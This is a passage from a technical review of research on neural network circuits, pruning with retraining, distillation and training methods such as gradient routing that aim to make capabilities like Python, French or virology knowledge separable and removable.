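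The circuits for common and rare tokens looked specialised because they had different connections and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections from one group's circuits also helped on other groups' tokens. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most groups shared gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable circuits. They also trained six small transformers that did use different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

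A circuit's accuracy also depends on how it is scored. In this study, a circuit is a set of connections, but many experiments keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Two capabilities don't necessarily use separate mechanisms just because their masks have little in common. If the masks for Python and French share 20% of their components, we also need to know how much two masks for French share. In the small classifier that Csordás and colleagues studied, repeated masks for the same task overlapped by 93%, so comparing masks for different tasks is meaningful. The comparison would be much less informative if repeated masks overlapped by only 25%.

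### What certification guarantees

Two methods published in 2026 offer different mathematical guarantees about circuits. Hadad and colleagues use software to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network, to within a tolerance, for every input in a small region around each example. An ordinary experiment would test only a few points in that region. In four small image networks, only 10 to 47% of circuits found by the ordinary method agreed with the network throughout the region. All the certified circuits did, and they were 2 to 26% larger.

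They can also certify that a circuit keeps working when the deleted parts take any values that the network could produce within a stated range of inputs. Only 33 to 63% of circuits found by replacing deleted parts with zeros or averages had this property. This guarantee is close to the protection against selective deletion that the XOR example shows is needed. Under certain conditions, combining the two guarantees ensures that adding parts to a valid circuit can't break it. Certification took between three and 90 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary search took less than a second. Current software can't certify circuits in large language models.

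In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that the choice of circuit doesn't depend on a few examples. In their main image experiments, they dropped each example with a probability of 60%, ran the search on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept only components that the search chose consistently, with a threshold of 95%. This guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one example would leave those components in the circuit. The method works with any search and adds little computation, so it's practical for larger networks.

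This makes circuits more stable, but a stable circuit can still be unfaithful, because a circuit would pass if the search exploited the same amplification every time. The results give some reason for concern, since on a set of difficult photographs the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of misleading features. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, and a pruned network that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Whatever explains the gains, a circuit that is right when the full network is wrong does not reproduce what the network does.

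### Controls for frozen-weight claims

These problems affect some evidence on entanglement more than others. When researchers delete 2% of a model's neurons and most of its abilities survive, those abilities are probably the original ones, because nearly all of the network still runs as it did in training. If a mask deletes nearly everything and the network can still do one task, that ability may be a new one built from old parts. The result still passes the separability test, which measures only the loss on the chosen inputs, but it is weak evidence that the ability was separate in the trained network.

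A claim based on a learned mask therefore needs several controls:

- **Random weights.** Run the same search on networks of the same shape with random weights, and choose the settings just as carefully as for the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this and cheaper variants, such as randomising a single block or shuffling the right answers. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.
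- **Nonsense tasks.** Keep the same inputs but assign arbitrary answers. The circuit for the real task should be much smaller at the same loss, and the size of the nonsense circuit indicates how much the search can invent.
- **Inputs outside the fitted set.** Choose inputs on which rival rules give different answers, like the same-gender names. The circuit should reproduce the full model's mistakes as well as its successes.
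- **Several seeds.** Repeat the search from different random starting points and report all the successful runs, including how much their circuits overlap and how they behave on new inputs.
- **Fixed normalization.** Hold the divisors at their values in the full network, and report the results without any rescaling of the final outputs.
- **Adversarial ablations.** Delete the most damaging selections of parts outside the circuit, as well as all of them at once.

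Researchers can also test the search method itself on a network whose circuit is already known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers that have built-in circuits but whose weights and activations resemble those of ordinary trained models. A method that misses the circuit in these transformers, or adds parts that don't belong to it, is likely to do the same in a model whose circuit is unknown.

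## Compression with retraining

Retraining helps a pruned network score well, but it may do so by restoring what pruning removed, which makes the score harder to interpret. Michaud and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a task that is very hard for networks to learn directly. If a pruned network quickly recovers its performance on such a task, it probably kept some of the mechanisms for it.

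### Parity and its parts

The parity of a list of bits is their XOR, as in the previous section. It is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Networks learn long parities slowly because finding only some of the right bits doesn't improve their predictions. If the parity depends on 16 random bits, a network that has found 15 of them does no better than one that has found none, since the last bit may reverse the answer. Gradient descent therefore has almost no signal to follow.

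Michaud and colleagues built a larger task out of parities. Each input starts with control bits, and each control bit has its own set of task bits later in the input. In what they call an atomic task, one control bit is on and the answer is the parity of its set. In a composite task, several control bits are on and the answer is the parity of all their sets combined. A network can solve a composite task by computing the parity of each set and then the parity of the results.

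The first experiment used four sets of four bits, so the composite was a 16-bit parity. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, on equal amounts of the four atomic tasks and the composite. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though they received five times as many composite examples as the first group.

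Depth also helped. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite from the mixed examples, and they took much longer than the deeper networks. Widening that layer to match the deeper network's number of weights did not help (16 of 40). This is consistent with the first layer computing the small parities and the second combining them. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad collection of text.

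Still, the result affects how we should interpret any measurement of retrained size. Networks of this shape can compute the 16-bit parity, since 27 of them did. Someone who had trained them only on the composite would have seen 40 failures and might have concluded that the task needs a bigger network. When a small network fails to learn a narrow skill from scratch, it may be because it had no easier examples to learn from first.

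### Removing one skill and keeping another

For the pruning experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two groups of tasks that used different input bits. Each group had three atomic tasks of three bits each and their nine-bit composite. The aim was for the pruned networks to still do the first composite task but not the second.

They ranked the neurons by ablation score, which is the change in loss on the first composite when a neuron is removed, and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. This greedy method is quick but crude. If two neurons perform the same function, each may score close to zero because the other still performs it, and the method may then delete both.

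With the weights frozen, accuracy on the first composite fell steeply as neurons were pruned. After 1,000 steps of further training on that composite, with 5,000 examples per step, accuracy recovered even in networks with many more neurons pruned. Michaud and colleagues argue that 1,000 steps are too few to learn the composite from its own examples, so the pruned networks must have kept part of the mechanism.

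The argument is plausible because finding only some of the bits in a nine-bit parity also doesn't help a network predict it, and this training included no atomic examples. But the 40 failures are not a direct control, because those networks had to find 16 relevant bits among 64. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 48,620 ways to choose nine from 18. Michaud and colleagues don't report training a fresh network on the nine-bit composite alone, which would have shown how much a network can learn in 1,000 steps.

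Michaud and colleagues pruned each network as far as they could while training could still bring the first composite back to 98% accuracy. A little more training could then often recover some of the second composite as well. The results varied greatly across the five network widths and five random seeds they tried, with some networks losing the second composite permanently and others recovering much of it. Some neurons had high ablation scores for tasks in both groups, although the groups shared no input bits.

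Michaud and colleagues call the two skills entangled, but their experiment does not establish this by the stricter test used here. They ranked neurons only by importance to the skill they wanted to keep, and did not look for neurons that mattered to the second composite but not to the first. They acknowledge that a better pruning strategy might have separated the two.

A different kind of training did remove the second skill. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network for 10,000 steps on the first composite with a penalty called the group lasso. The penalty treats each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights as one list, computes the list's length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and adds up the lengths for all neurons. Two neurons with lengths 3 and 4 add 7 to the penalty, while one neuron of length 5 adds only 5, although the squared weights total 25 in both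 cases. Training with this penalty therefore tends to concentrate the computation in a few neurons and shrink the weights of the rest to zero.

After this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network further, and they could not recover the second composite at any level of pruning. But 10,000 steps that penalize every weight and never reward the second skill would probably erase that skill wherever it was stored. The result is useful to anyone who wants a narrow network, but it is weak evidence about how the original network had arranged its skills.

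### Even digits and Python code

Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with other ways of making a small specialised network. They started from a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons that recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and wanted a smaller one that recognised only even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning followed by recovery training needed fewer examples at a given size than distillation or training from scratch. Aggressive pruning could also reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods could not. So here too, small networks that can do the task exist, but training from scratch often fails to find them.

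The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion weights, and the narrow task was predicting Python code. Deleting neurons with the weights frozen raised the loss quickly, but a modest amount of training on Python brought it back down. A second round also removed channels of the residual stream, with cuts ranging from half of the neurons and channels to 90% of both. At a given size and amount of data, the pruned models did substantially better than models trained from scratch, including those trained to imitate an eight-billion-weight teacher. The group lasso made the Llama model easier to prune, but pruning first and then retraining was more efficient.

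After retraining, the choice of what to delete hardly mattered. Michaud and colleagues removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual channels, either by score or at random. The model pruned by score did better at first. By step 5,365, it had matched the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

They take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that their scores could find. The scores could have missed one, because they were estimated from gradients instead of by testing each component. For neurons, the estimates agreed fairly well with true ablation scores (a correlation of 0.80 between their logarithms). For residual channels the correlation was 0.05, so the "targeted" choice of channels was already close to random.

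Recovery training can also hide differences between components. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) found that image networks pruned at random recovered as fast as carefully pruned ones. With a tenth of the training data, nearly every pruning strategy reached its best accuracy after two passes. If a network can recover from losing any half of its parts, its performance after retraining can't show whether some parts mattered more than others. Performance before retraining is more informative, and by that measure Michaud and colleagues' scores beat random choice.

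The researchers list further limitations. They did not tune the training settings for each size of language model, so all the methods might perform better than reported. They also did not test the digit networks or the Llama models on anything outside the narrow task. We therefore do not know whether the Python models lost their knowledge of Roman history or the French language, and the Llama experiment is evidence about how to make a small Python model efficiently. Only the parity experiment tested whether a network could lose one skill and keep another.

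### Pruned networks against fresh ones

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) examined the leading methods for removing whole structures from image networks. They found that fine-tuning the pruned network gave results no better than training a network of the same shape from random weights. They concluded that pruning was often useful for the smaller network's shape, and that the weights kept from the original network contributed little.

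Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, proposed at about the same time, gives inherited weights a different role. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the surviving weights to their values from before training, and trained again. The sparse network could match the full one, but it did much worse with new random starting values, as Xu and colleagues note when explaining their own results. The reset undoes the changes training made to the surviving weights, so the advantage must come from the choice of connections together with their starting values. A pruned network can therefore learn faster than a fresh one without keeping any trained mechanism.

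Xu and colleagues extended the comparison to language models in June 2026. They halved their model in eight ways, including the channel deletion described earlier, and retrained each pruned network on 50 billion tokens. For each method, they also trained new networks from scratch with the same shape or the same pattern of deleted weights, on 50 billion tokens and on 250 billion, the total used to train the pruned network. The table gives average accuracy on the eight question-answering tests.

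| Removed (method) | Just after pruning | Retrained, 50 billion | Fresh, 50 billion | Fresh, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layers (Minitron depth) | 41.5% | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| channels (Minitron width) | 33.5% | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| heads and MLP neurons (FLAP) | 48.6% | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| channels, learned mask (Sheared LLaMA) | 63.3% | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
| two of every four weights (Wanda) | 56.0% | 66.7% | 61.5% | 66.2% |
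| two of every four weights (SparseGPT) | 60.9% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 67.1% |
| any half of the weights (Wanda) | 64.3% | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| any half of the weights (SparseGPT) | 65.4% | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

Sheared LLaMA and SparseGPT adjust weights while they prune, so the scores in their first column are not pure frozen-weight results. Even so, retraining removed most of the score differences between the cuts, narrowing the range from 32 percentage points just after pruning to less than four.

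With 50 billion tokens each, the pruned network beat the fresh one by four to nine points. Most of that lead was a head start that shrank with further training. For the model that lost half its layers, it fell from 10.9 points after 10 billion tokens to 3.7 after 50 billion and 0.8 after 500 billion. The lead also shrank with deeper cuts, from 3.7 points with 16 of the 32 layers left to zero with two left. Networks pruned to fewer channels kept more of their lead and were still five points ahead at the same overall reduction.

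When the fresh networks were trained on 250 billion tokens, their results were close to those of the pruned networks. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning individual weights keeps an advantage while removing larger structures does not. Their averages support this only loosely, because FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which both remove larger structures, stayed ahead of the longer-trained fresh networks, and one of the four weight-pruned models fell behind. All these gaps are under two points, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary from run to run.

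The comparison is relevant to entanglement mainly because it measures how much retraining can do by itself. All the training used general web text, which rewarded every capability at once, so the comparison could not show whether a network can lose one capability while keeping another.

### Uneven damage and uneven recovery

Average scores can hide the complete loss of a particular ability. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole blocks (each an attention layer with its MLP) from four small models trained to follow instructions, choosing the blocks that changed the residual stream least. They then briefly retrained the models on six kinds of examples and tracked six capabilities, including function calling, in which a model writes a command in an exact format for another program to carry out.

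In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing one of the 16 blocks left every capability except mathematics with at least 75% of its original score. Removing two reduced function calling to 0% of its original score and instruction following to 43%. The table shows the effects of removing two blocks and then retraining, as percentages of the unpruned model's score.

| Capability | After pruning | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million tokens |
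|---|---|---|---|
| function calling | 0% | 88% | 90% |
| structured output | 6% | 149% | 133% |
| mathematics | 7% | 38% | 58% |
| instruction following | 43% | 67% | 70% |
| refusing unsafe requests, answering safe ones | 75% | 104% | 102% |
| knowledge | 76% | 115% | 115% |

The knowledge scores mean little because the unpruned model did only slightly better than chance on that test. After pruning, it scored at chance.

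Function calling and mathematics fell to at most 7% of their original scores in all four models. After a million tokens of retraining, function calling recovered to at least 88% in three of them, but only to 54% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had lost a quarter of its blocks. Mathematics recovered slowly in all four and never passed 58%. Longer retraining lowered function calling in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 93% after one million tokens to 77% after 4.48 million.

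Much of the initial collapse came from badly formatted output. After pruning, a program could parse only 6% of the Llama model's attempted function calls. Under scoring this strict, a model can drop to zero just by misplacing brackets and commas, and a little retraining may fix that. Mathematics requires several correct steps in a row, which may be why it recovered more slowly.

The recovery figures also include new learning, since performance on structured output rose to 149% of its original level. The training examples closely resembled the tests, and the mathematics examples came from the training half of the same collection as the test problems. Dhoka and colleagues say the recovery may therefore be smaller on other tasks that call for the same abilities.

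A different kind of cut damages capabilities in a different order. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed attention heads and MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of whole blocks. Instruction following declined first, falling from 0.74 to 0.41 on a standard test with 30% removed, while knowledge and reasoning declined gradually and kept over half of their original accuracy with 50% removed. In Dhoka and colleagues' models, instruction following was on average the least damaged of the six capabilities once they corrected for guessing. The models also differ in size, so the type of cut may not fully explain the difference, but neither order can be taken as a ranking of how fragile the capabilities are in themselves.

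Salim and colleagues also varied the recovery data for a smaller model. General instructions helped slightly more than mathematics problems did, even on the mathematics test. They infer that part of the lost score came from a failure to answer coherently. This is weak evidence, because the differences were around one percentage point or less and they did each training run only once, but it is consistent with the malformed function calls.

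### Preserved, moved or rebuilt

When a capability returns after retraining, the original mechanism may have survived the cut, or training may have moved it to other components or built a new one. Retraining built a new mechanism in the two-neuron network. Neither of the original neurons ignored b, but after one was removed, retraining produced a neuron that did.

Researchers have claimed to see mechanisms move to different neurons during retraining. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to label names in text, then deleted the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. DistilBERT's labelling score (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.94 to 0.03, then recovered to 0.92 after two more passes through the training data. After retraining, the neurons that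 responded to place names were in earlier layers, and many had previously responded to similar words.

The recovery could be relocation or ordinary learning. The retraining used the same labelled names as the original fine-tuning, which had taken only three passes, so recovery in two passes is not surprisingly fast. Lo and colleagues located the concept by how neurons responded, which does not establish that the model used those neurons. In a second model, DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the supposed place-name neurons, which casts some doubt on how the neurons were ranked.

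A more recent claim of movement probably has a simpler explanation in how the student was initialized. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student. One task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student did this nearly as well as the teacher (87.3% against 94.0%). Attention in one head of the student's layer 4 closely matched that in an important head of the teacher's layer 9, with a correlation of 0.945, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe as active remapping. But the student's makers had initialized it by copying every other layer of the teacher, and the matching head is number 1 in its layer in both models. Most likely the student inherited the head along with the rest of its layer, and training changed it little.

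The student lost another of the teacher's mechanisms completely. Given a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 94.8% of the time. DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This loss did not show in its general language scores. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in pruned models, where pruning can reverse a circuit's effect and the usual measure of text prediction may rank the reversed model as the less damaged one.

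Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, traced how the same two models continue a sequence of numbers. The student kept some of the teacher's functions, merged others into single components and dropped a few, and it relied more heavily on the components that remained. Haskins and Adams saw similar patterns in a pair of larger Llama models. Compression can affect different steps of one computation differently, so it may be a mistake to look for a single outcome for each capability.

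Learning speed is the most common evidence that something survived pruning. If a pruned network regains a capability much faster than a fresh network of the same shape learns it, then it inherited something useful. Pruned language models can pass this test easily. Xu and colleagues' fresh half-depth network averaged only 49.8% after 10 billion tokens, while Dhoka and colleagues restored most of function calling with one million tokens. Nobody would expect a random network to learn function calling from so little text. But an intact model that reads English well and has never seen a function call might learn the skill from a million tokens, and so might a damaged model that still reads English well.

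A better control would therefore be a network that has everything except the capability in question. In the parity experiment, one could train a network only on the second group of tasks, prune it in the same way, and see how fast it learns the first composite. If it took far longer than 1,000 steps, then the recovery Michaud and colleagues saw would have to depend on machinery specific to the first group. This comparison would also control for the lottery-ticket possibility that a pruned network learns quickly only because it has a good starting point.

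Comparing a targeted cut with random pruning tests only whether the chosen components mattered. The comparison is most useful before retraining and early in it, while the difference between the two is still visible. Retraining also needs its own baseline, a network that is retrained without being pruned. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image transformers, found that fine-tuning without pruning changed most measures of the network's internal organisation at least as much as pruning 70% of the weights did. Anyone who compares a pruned and retrained network only with the original may therefore attribute to pruning changes that retraining caused.

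A compressed model's mistakes also help show whether retraining kept the original mechanism, because a rebuilt one has no particular reason to fail where the original failed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) alternates between cutting a model's weakest connections and training a small add-on to reproduce the original outputs through the connections that remain. The resulting circuits predicted the original model's failures better than frozen circuits of the same size did. Retraining can therefore give a more faithful small network than a frozen mask, at least when it aims to copy the original model's behaviour, including its errors, and not just to get the right answers.

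The clearest evidence that a capability survived pruning is its return after training on data that don't teach it. If a model pruned for Python regains its French after training only on Python, it can't have relearned French from examples, so much of that ability must have remained in the surviving weights. Deeb and Roger's unlearning result, mentioned at the start, is similar, since training on chemistry and other subjects restored answers about business. An engineer who wants to remove French should therefore test for it just after pruning, again after recovery training on Python, and once more after a short period of training on French. If the pruned model learns French no faster than a comparable model that was never trained on it, the pruning probably removed the capability.

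## Whether pruning or training can make capabilities separable

Pruning might make a network's capabilities easier to separate if it mostly removes the connections between them. An engineer could then prune a model before cutting out an unwanted ability. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) gave some early support for this idea by showing that the weights of simple networks formed clearer clusters after pruning. But pruning may make the weights look more clustered without much changing how the network computes its answers.

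Siyu Zhang set out to distinguish these possibilities in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the study of image transformers mentioned in the previous section.

### Pruning with a control

The main model, DeiT-III, treats patches of a photograph as tokens and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, mostly with Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its size times the strength of its input. The pruned models then had two passes of recovery training, either on labelled photographs or by imitating the original model. A control model was trained on the same labels without being pruned. The original classified 83.7% of photographs correctly, and the control 81.6%. After recovery on labels, accuracy was 80.4% with 70% of the weights removed and 61.5% with 90% removed.

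Without the control, we might blame pruning for changes that fine-tuning alone can cause. For each class, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last block that mattered most and measured how well each one distinguished that class from the others, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The average fell from 0.853 in the original model to 0.791 in the 70%-pruned model and 0.773 in the control, so fine-tuning was enough to cause the loss.

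Zhang measured clustering by treating each MLP block as a graph and dividing it into 12 clusters with a standard algorithm. Adding up the share of each cluster's connection weight that leads outside the cluster gives a total for the block. The modularity gap is how far this total falls below the total for the same weights in shuffled positions. The comparison with shuffled weights is necessary because sparse graphs are easier to divide, whatever they compute. In the 2020 experiments, pruning increased clustering even in networks trained on random data, but only because it made them sparser.

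The modularity gap was 0.27 in both the original and the control, 0.54 after 70% pruning and 1.03 after 90%. Pruning therefore made the weights more modular, though the change is smaller than it sounds. Dividing the gap by 12 shows that the average share of weight leaving a cluster was about 2 percentage points below the shuffled level in the original and 9 points below it in the most heavily pruned model. When Zhang kept the pruned positions fixed and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap for the 70% model dropped from 0.54 to 0.33, so most of the added structure was in the pattern of missing weights.

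### Comparing circuits fairly

A class circuit is a set of nodes that can reproduce the model's decision about one class, such as whether a photograph shows an American alligator. Zhang learned a mask over 74,160 nodes for each of 100 classes and held the deleted nodes at their average activations.

The method avoids several problems with learned masks that came up earlier. Each mask had to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and normalization could not amplify a signal beyond its strength in the full model. Zhang also trained masks on labels, using a nonsense task that counted photographs of an unrelated class as the target class. The resulting circuits were right by these labels on 92.9% of new photographs, although the full model never makes this substitution.

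Circuits from different models also need to be equally faithful, because a circuit can be smaller if it copies its model less accurately. Zhang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a model answers "alligator" for 10 photographs out of 100, a circuit that never gives this answer agrees with it 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. For each class, Zhang found the model whose circuit had the lowest kappa and trimmed the other models' circuits until their kappa fell to that level. The original model's alligator circuit, for example, shrank from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

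The table shows the results for the original and for the pruned models that recovered on labels.

| Model | Modularity gap | Circuit, share of nodes | Circuit, share of remaining weights | Shared core, share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% | 2.66% |
| 70% pruned | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% | 2.90% |
| 90% pruned | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% | 3.11% |

The pruned models' circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original's, but the whole models had shrunk by roughly the same factors. Measured in nodes, the circuits of the four pruned models (two recovered by training on labels and two by imitation) were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than the original's. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning added another 0.58.

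We can be more confident that the circuits didn't shrink than that they grew. Ablation damages pruned models more, whichever nodes are removed. When Zhang held a random tenth of the nodes at their averages, the original kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% models about half and the 90% models almost none, so a pruned model may need a larger circuit just to stay accurate during the test. Replacing deleted nodes with activations from other photographs, instead of averages, left no clear difference in circuit size between the original and the 90% model that recovered by imitation. Without the limit on amplification, the pruned models' circuits were slightly smaller than the original's, though the difference was within the margin of error. The 15% figure isn't a minimum, since masks trained with a stronger penalty could be equally faithful with about half as many nodes.

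### What the classes share

A circuit is only worth counting if it contains the weights its class depends on. To check this, Zhang removed 70% of the original model's weights in one step, with no recovery training. Then, for one class at a time, he or she put back removed weights that were in that class's circuit in the original model. This undid 93% of the damage, measured as the drop in the log-probability of the right class, summed over all 100 classes. Pruning had cut accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and putting back weights from the alligator circuit raised it to 92% again.

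The controls restored weights from other classes' circuits, from random sets of nodes, or from outside the circuit but with similar pruning scores. None undid more than 42% of the damage. This is good evidence that each class's circuit contains what that class needs. But it doesn't test separability, because restoring weights for one class doesn't show what removing them would do to the others. Restoring one class's circuit also raised accuracy on photographs of other classes by about four percentage points, so some of its weights were useful for those classes too.

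The shared core, meaning the nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits, measures overlap directly. In the original model, it contained 2.66% of all nodes, or roughly 2,000. Random circuits with the same number of nodes in each part of the network would share 0.19%, about a fourteenth as many. Most classes therefore depend on some of the same nodes, as we might expect if they all need to detect edges and textures.

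This doesn't make the classes entangled. The core is only about 18% of an average circuit, which leaves room for nodes that only one class needs. Csordás and colleagues removed single classes from smaller image networks with little damage to the rest. But a node could belong to 89 of the 100 circuits without counting as part of the core, so the other 82% of a circuit may include nodes that many classes share. Some of the differences between circuits also come from the search, since two searches for the same class in the same model had an average intersection over union of only 0.65.

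Pruning did not reduce the sharing between circuits. Relative to circuit size, the shared core was about the same after 70% pruning and about 11% larger after 90%. This suggests that pruning an image transformer does not make its computation more separable.

### Training clusters into the wiring

Another approach is to encourage clusters during training. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) showed that this is possible in simple networks with little loss of accuracy. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) examined how such networks use their clusters.

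They divided each chosen layer into four equal groups and measured its clusterability, C, as the sum of the squared weights inside groups divided by the sum of all squared weights. They then trained the network to minimize the usual loss minus a multiple of C. In an image network trained without this reward for clusterability, the best division into two groups that they found had a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

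The reward changed the wiring as intended. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with no connections between groups in any of its components. In an image network, the circuits for individual classes also shrank. An ordinary network's circuits had 61% more weights on average. The missing connections between groups can't directly explain this difference, because they account for only 1,024 of the 271,424 weights.

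But the groups were no more specialised than arbitrary groups in an ordinary network. One group in the clustered image network could recognise trucks by itself, and removing it ruined truck recognition, but Golechha and colleagues found similar specialisation without the reward. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised by topic with or without the reward, and the clustered model performed worse. It is not very surprising that the reward didn't make the groups more specialised, because it depends only on the weights and doesn't favour putting trucks in one group and ships in another.

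Béna and Goodman had reached a similar result by limiting the connections between the two halves of their network. The halves specialised clearly only when very few connections joined them, and the researchers suggest that other ways of producing specialisation may work better.

One way to encourage separation during training is to penalise the information that two groups of neurons share. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* tried this on recurrent networks with a memory task that had two independent channels. Without the penalty, neurons responded to mixtures of the two channels, although the task didn't require it. With the penalty, the groups specialised and the networks still performed well. The experiment shows that independent tasks can end up mixed, but they don't always. The two sums that Csordás and colleagues studied used mostly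 separate weights without any encouragement.

### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls function more directly. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. With gradient routing, the whole network still processes each example, but the experimenter chooses which part the example can adjust.

In the simplest experiment, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilt the pictures. Pictures of 0 to 4 were used to train only the first half of the 32 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only the second half. A penalty pushed the numbers towards zero to keep each half from carrying information it didn't need. A separate decoder, given only the second half, could rebuild 5 to 9 but gave almost the same output for every picture of 0 to 4.

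This separation is notable because the digits have a lot in common. When Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary network on only five of the digits, its code also worked well for the other five. A network trained on all ten could therefore use the same features for both groups. Routing made the network keep the groups separate, presumably by learning some of the same strokes twice.

Their largest language model, with 700 million weights, was less cleanly divided. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and let training on those tokens change only 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP blocks. Deleting those neurons failed the separability test, because it raised the loss by 1.69 on a collection of texts about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. A little training on ordinary text reversed most of the increase there. After further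 training on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

Later versions deal with this problem during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues switched off the reserved weights whenever the network trained on text labelled as general, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. Reaching the same level of general knowledge took about 5% more computation than usual.

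After the reserved weights were deleted, the routed model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to reach the level of a model trained normally. A model that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million, and one that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million. The routed model therefore passes the test proposed at the end of the previous section, because it relearned biology no faster than a model that had never studied it.

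Routing also works when some of the unwanted text has no label. Once the reserved weights contain useful features for a subject, training on unlabelled text about that subject tends to use and strengthen them, so the rest of the network learns less of it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a model of 64 million weights trained on English and Spanish stories, with some weights reserved for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. This leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest tested was still tiny by current standards.

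*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the approach at larger sizes, in models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. Each MLP block had a small extra module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trained that subject's module, but trained the shared part of the network only some of the time. At every size, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data. The modules also worked in any combination, so one training run can produce many different models.

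When half of the labels were missing, routing worked better than filtering the data in a model with 800 million weights. Roland and colleagues express each result as the fraction of normal training that would reach the same loss. For the unwanted subjects, that fraction was 0.85 with filtering, because the filter missed the unlabelled text, and 0.60 with routing.

### Whether separation has to begin with training

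Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity or modularity, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. This would explain why Gao and colleagues found small circuits in transformers that were sparse throughout training, while Zhang found none in pruned ones. Wanda and simple magnitude pruning also select which weights to remove without taking classes into account, so they don't favour a class-specific organisation.

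The contrast between the two studies is less clear than it looks. Zhang describes the sixteenfold difference in Gao and colleagues' circuits as a difference in connections, and by that count the pruned image circuits were smaller too. The studies also used different kinds of model and very different tasks. The recovery training was short and used a low learning rate, so the pruned models had little chance to reorganise. The problem may be too little training after pruning rather than the late timing of the pruning.

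Zhang proposes training the same architecture with sparse weights from scratch. To distinguish between the explanations, an experiment would need at least four models with the same architecture and data:

- a dense model;
- a pruned model with brief recovery training;
- a pruned model with as much training after pruning as before it;
- a model that is sparse from the first step, with the same final number of weights.

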